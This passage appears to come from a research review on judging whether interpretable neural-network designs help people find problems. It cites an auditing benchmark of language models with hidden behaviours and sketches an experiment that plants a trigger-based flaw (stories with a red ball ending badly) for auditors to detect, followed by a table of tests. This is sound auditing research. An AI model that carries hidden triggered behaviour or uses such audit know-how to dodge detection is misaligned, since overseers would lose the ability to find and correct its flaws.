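*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the exercise on a larger scale, using an AI investigator and 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Tools that looked good when tested on their own often failed to make the investigator more successful. Similarly, a new architecture could easily raise the AutoInterp score without helping anyone find a problem.

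Neither study compared architectures, but a version that does would be simple to set up with small transformers. Researchers could train both designs on children's stories with a planted flaw, such as that any story mentioning a red ball ends badly. They would need to confirm that both networks learned the flaw equally strongly. Auditors who don't know the flaw would then get the weights, the same analysis tools and two hours. Some of the networks should have no flaw, to show how often auditors report one that isn't there. Another group of auditors should see only the stories the models write. If that group does just as well, the flaw is too easy to spot in the stories to test interpretability.

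A comparison that only counts how many flaws auditors find needs many flaws to be reliable. If auditors found 18 of 20 flaws in the new design and 12 of 20 in the ordinary one, Fisher's exact test shows that equally good designs would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6.5% of the time. Recording the time to each discovery gives more information from the same number of audits.

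Researchers can also test interpretability without planting a flaw, by predicting a failure as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. To compare architectures this way, we would need to know whether the same researchers could have predicted the error from a dense model, and how long they would have needed. Nobody recorded this, though the comparison would have been possible because dense models make the same error.

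Singh and colleagues' data-analysis problems for AI agents come closest to a practical test of searched models. Supporting a claim about human understanding would require repeating the experiment with human analysts.

### Which tests have the existing models faced?

The table covers the main published results from four lines of work, two of which did not involve a search. For weight-sparse transformers, it also includes tests by Drori and by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim.

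| Test | XNAS | AGENTIC-IMODELS | Sparse transformer (TopK) | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Not attempted | Doesn't apply to fitted regression models | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Equal loss or size | Not attempted; more introspectable networks were smaller | Not attempted; both scores reported for every model | Passed for both | Passed at equal loss for circuit size; not attempted for single weights |
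| Several seeds or runs | Not attempted | Three similar searches, with widely varying results | Not attempted for AutoInterp | Not attempted for the 16-fold comparison |
| Random search, equal budget | Not attempted | Not attempted | No search to test | No search to test |
| New scores or data | Partly passed; the debugging tests reuse the score's own distances | Passed by most models; failed by those that memorised answers | Partly passed; small circuits, but none from dense models to compare | Passed for single weights on new text |
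| Known mechanism | Not attempted | Partly passed; some questions concern known formulas | Known units, unknown algorithm | Failed by the pruning method, which found a circuit for a nonsense task |
| Outside human readers | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted; the researchers labelled 20 neurons | Not attempted; the researchers read three circuits |
| Practical task | Partly passed; automated detection of wrong labels | Passed with AI agents | Not attempted | Partly passed; predicted errors on long lists, with no timed comparison |
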